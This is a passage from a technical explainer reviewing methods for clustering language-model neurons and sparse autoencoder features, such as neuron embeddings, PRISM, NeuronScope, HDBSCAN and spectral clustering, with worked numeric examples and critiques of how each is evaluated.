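All three tokens activate the neuron equally. Foote measures distance as one minus cosine similarity and uses agglomerative clustering with a distance threshold of 0.5. With the original vectors, *shore* and *May* in the travel articles are 0.31 apart and would merge, while the two occurrences of *shore* are 1.38 apart. With neuron embeddings, *shore* and *May* are 1 apart and the two occurrences of *shore* are 0 apart.

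This method depends on the coordinate system, which is a weakness. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees changes neither the neuron's activations nor the distances between the original vectors. But the weights become (1.41, 0, 0), and all three embeddings become (4, 0, 0), so the difference between *shore* and *May* disappears. Neuron embeddings can separate meanings only if the model's individual coordinates happen to distinguish them.

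Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 Small and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 texts that activated it to at least 75% of its highest known activation. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, including two related clusters about numbers of events. For another neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered examples of a second one by almost 50 to 1. Someone reading 20 random examples for such a neuron would have about a 67% chance of missing the second behaviour, compared with 14% for 100 examples.

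The 75% limit can still miss weaker responses. In the first table, n2 reaches only 67% of its maximum on months, so Foote's method would discard those examples and n2 would seem to respond only to rivers.

Foote tested the method against clustering the original vectors. Neuron embeddings reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. This doesn't show that the members of a cluster share a meaning. Multiplying the vectors by another neuron's weights would have been a useful control, since any weights that suppress some coordinates might tighten the clusters. Foote also didn't compare descriptions of the clusters with a single description of the whole neuron.

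### Five descriptions or one

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, turns each into a vector with a separate language model, and uses k-means to divide them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts.

To score a description, the researchers generated texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activations on these with those on control texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random matching text activates the neuron more than a random control text does, so 0.5 is chance level. The single descriptions come from two earlier methods, one for GPT-2 XL and another for the other models:

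| What was described | Best of five | Average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of five descriptions scores higher than a single description, but picking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52 and the best of five was 0.65, about the same as the genuine single description. The best of five genuine descriptions scored 0.85, which is good evidence that at least one of them usually fits the neuron. But the average genuine description scores no better than a single one, so the table doesn't show that these neurons have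 five separate meanings. For autoencoder features, even the best of five scores no better than the single description.

PRISM also groups texts by their overall content instead of by what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to the word "the" could have separate clusters for texts about sport, law and cooking. With a fixed number of clusters, k-means may also put a rare behaviour in the same cluster as a common one.

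### Splitting explanations with NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about a neuron instead of the texts that activate it. GPT-4o first drafts several broad explanations from texts that strongly activate the neuron. It then splits these into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". Another model turns the conditions into vectors, and the clustering method HDBSCAN groups them. NeuronScope then selects the condition closest to the centre of each cluster.

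The last step revises the selected conditions. A language model uses each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates. NeuronScope keeps the best one and repeats the process up to five times.

If the drafts miss a pattern, clustering the statements can't recover it. Patterns in the drafts can also get lost. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the first draft was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation. Three of the six are about "#" or the start of a code comment, so the number of clusters can overstate the number of meanings.

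Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Using NeuronScope, they found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two. Revising the explanations raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. They describe only one set of held-out texts and apparently used it both to choose candidates and to report scores, so some of the gain may come from choosing candidates that happened to suit those texts.

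These gains are measured against NeuronScope's own explanations before revision, not against a single description. The only comparison with an existing single-description method shows both methods' explanations for five Llama neurons side by side, without scores. In one example, the single description lists university towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope's three explanations are the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. It is hard to tell from the wording which version is more accurate.

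### Clustering feature directions with HDBSCAN

Sparse autoencoder features avoid part of the problem because several can be active on the same token. Each feature has its own direction, a column of the decoder matrix, and researchers can cluster these directions without collecting examples for each feature.

HDBSCAN looks for regions where points are dense and can leave isolated points unassigned. This suits features with no close relatives, which k-means would force into a cluster. As the HDBSCAN documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works* explains, the method starts with each point's core distance, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance $d(a,b)$ between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

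$$d_{\mathrm{reach}}(a,b)=\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

This moves isolated points farther from everything else, so they are less likely to form a chain between two groups. HDBSCAN then builds a single-linkage tree from the new distances.

Suppose seven feature directions lie in a plane at angles of 0, 2, 5, 40, 44, 46 and 100 degrees. If $k=2$, the last direction has a core distance of 56, because its second-nearest neighbour is at 44. The tree then breaks up as the distance limit falls:

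| Distance limit falls below | What happens |
|---|---|
| 56 | 100 separates from the rest |
| 35 | {0, 2, 5} separates from {40, 44, 46} |
| 6 | {40, 44, 46} breaks up |
| 5 | {0, 2, 5} breaks up |

The researcher also chooses a minimum cluster size, here three. The first separation splits off only one point, so HDBSCAN treats that point as dropping out of the cluster. The second creates two groups of at least three points, so it counts as a split.

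To choose between a large cluster and the smaller ones inside it, HDBSCAN calculates how long each lasts as the limit falls. With $\lambda=1/\text{distance}$, the stability of a cluster $C$ is

$$\sum_{p\in C}(\lambda_p-\lambda_{\mathrm{birth}})$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{birth}}$ is the value at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_p$ the value at which point $p$ leaves it. The two small clusters have stabilities of 3 × (1/5 − 1/35) = 0.51 and 3 × (1/6 − 1/35) = 0.41. The cluster of all seven has only 1/56 + 6/35 = 0.19, so HDBSCAN keeps the two small ones. The direction at 100 degrees belongs to neither and stays unassigned.

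Most points in a high-dimensional space may be isolated. The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* applies HDBSCAN to images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 50 numbers. The clusters match the digits almost perfectly but contain only 17% of the images. Decoder directions can be even harder to cluster. HDBSCAN has left more than 90% of the features in Gemma-2-2B autoencoders unassigned, so clear groups such as "northern", "southern" and "western" may not represent the dictionary as a whole. The HDBSCAN documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends lowering $k$ to leave fewer points unassigned, but this also weakens the protection against chains.

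### Projecting to two dimensions first

Another way to reduce the number of unassigned points is to project the data with UMAP before clustering. Projecting the digits to two dimensions raised the share of assigned points to 99%, and the clusters still matched the digits well (adjusted Rand index 0.92). However, the UMAP documentation warns that UMAP can create false gaps within clusters. Decoder directions lack the known labels that can reveal such mistakes in the digits.

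For the related method t-SNE, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how misleading a map can be. t-SNE converts the distance between two points into a probability that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on the map to reproduce these probabilities. The probability of point $j$ being a neighbour of point $i$ is

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

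where $\sigma_i$ adjusts to the spacing around point $i$. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

Decoder directions are especially vulnerable to this effect. Suppose all directions have length 1, and the features in each group have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to each other and 0 to all other features. Squared distances are then 1.8 within groups and 2 between them, and the average silhouette is just 0.05. Subtracting 1.8 from both gives 0 and 0.2, as if the features in each group were identical. t-SNE draws the same map for both sets of distances, so very weak groups can look perfectly separate.

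Those groups still reflect a real difference in similarity, but the map greatly exaggerates it. Bergam and colleagues also prove that when all the distances are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can produce completely different maps. In that case, even the groups may come from noise. Their proofs concern t-SNE and don't show that UMAP fails in the same way. Clustering the original vectors and using the map only for display avoids the problem with either method. If researchers can find clusters only after projection, they should check whether vectors in the same group are more similar to each other than to other vectors in the original space.

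### Spectral clustering of features that fire together

Features can also belong together because they are active in the same texts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block.

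Several measures can turn these counts into a similarity. The one that best matched the features' directions was the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of blocks with both features, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers with only the first and only the second, and $d$ is the number with neither. Phi is Pearson's correlation for values of 0 or 1. Suppose two features each occur in 10 of 1,000 blocks. If they share eight blocks, phi is 0.80, and if they share none, it is −0.01. The share of blocks in which both features are present or both absent is 99.6% in the first case and 98% in the second, so it hardly separates the two.

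Spectral clustering treats the features as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar features. It gives each feature $i$ a number $v_i$ so that strongly linked features get similar numbers. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of a link, the aim is to make this sum small:

$$\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

Giving every feature the same number would make the sum zero, so the method requires the numbers to vary around zero. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a link of 0.8, as do features 3 and 4, and all other links are 0.1. The numbers (1, 1, −1, −1) give a sum of 1.6, while (1, −1, 1, −1) give 7.2. The first set is the best possible, and it separates features 1 and 2 from features 3 and 4. To find more groups, the method computes several sets of numbers and usually applies k-means to them. Because the method uses the whole network of links, two features that rarely occur together can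 still share a cluster if they occur with the same other features.

With two clusters, Li and colleagues found one for program code and mathematics and another for ordinary English. With three, the English cluster split mainly into features for dialogue and short messages and features for scientific papers. These groups correspond to types of documents, as one would expect from counting features over 256 tokens. By this measure, the features for opening and closing brackets may belong together even if they write very different directions. Counting features only when they are active on the same token would show which ones combine to represent a single word.

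Li and colleagues also tested whether features that occur together have similar directions. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the two sets of clusters. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's group from its direction scored 74 standard deviations higher than one that used random directions.

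These figures rule out chance but don't show that the relationship is strong. With 16,000 features, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between two properties would be about 12 standard deviations from zero. According to the study, single features may not be the right unit of analysis, since groups of features can also have a clear interpretation.

### Exploring features at several levels

Large dictionaries have too many features to inspect one by one. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* presents Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2 on maps at several levels of detail. GPT5-mini describes each feature from the 16 contexts that activate it most, and another model turns the descriptions into vectors. The maps therefore group features by their descriptions, without using the features' directions or how often they occur together.

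The tool builds the levels by linking similar descriptions and simulating random walks along the links. The descriptions visited most often become landmarks on the next, coarser map. A user can select a landmark to see the features it represents one level down. One landmark represented 20 features for symbols and markers, which the more detailed map split into programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators.

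The placeholder group shows a risk of clustering features by their descriptions. The prompt for GPT5-mini put double angle brackets around the activating tokens, and the group includes features described as responding to such brackets. These descriptions probably reflect the prompt's notation rather than the original text. The paper gives examples of what a user can find but doesn't measure how accurate the groups are or whether the tool helps people find features faster. Its maps use a version of UMAP, so gaps between groups may not be real.

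### Splits and errors in the dictionary

All these clusters depend on the autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this size is different from the number of features in the model, which is unknown. A larger dictionary may have separate features for "north" in weather reports, addresses and place names, so finding more or larger clusters may reflect the dictionary's size.

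*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looked for such splits in published autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. It clustered the decoder directions and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance in each cluster. The median cluster had 2.18 features per dimension for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral, which suggests that several features often divide up one shared structure. But directions with nothing in common can also have a ratio above 1. For example, ten perpendicular directions need eight dimensions to reach 80%, for a ratio of 1.25.

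Cosine similarity may not group features that represent parts of the same structure. If features for the days of the week are arranged in a circle, those on opposite sides point in opposite directions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means but replaces each centre with a line, plane or larger subspace. All the days could then share a cluster because they lie in the same plane. The method still requires choosing the number of clusters, and the study ran it with 512 and 768.

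Clustering cannot separate features that the autoencoder has merged, though it can group those that the autoencoder has split. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate them by learning to reconstruct activations. Suppose "Friday" and "the 13th" always appear together in the training text, and the model represents them with directions $u$ and $v$ of equal strength. A single feature with the direction $u+v$ reconstructs the activations just as well as two features and is sparser, so the training objective favours it. Any clustering method will then receive one feature where the model has two. Training another autoencoder on text in which the two sometimes occur separately could reveal that they are distinct.
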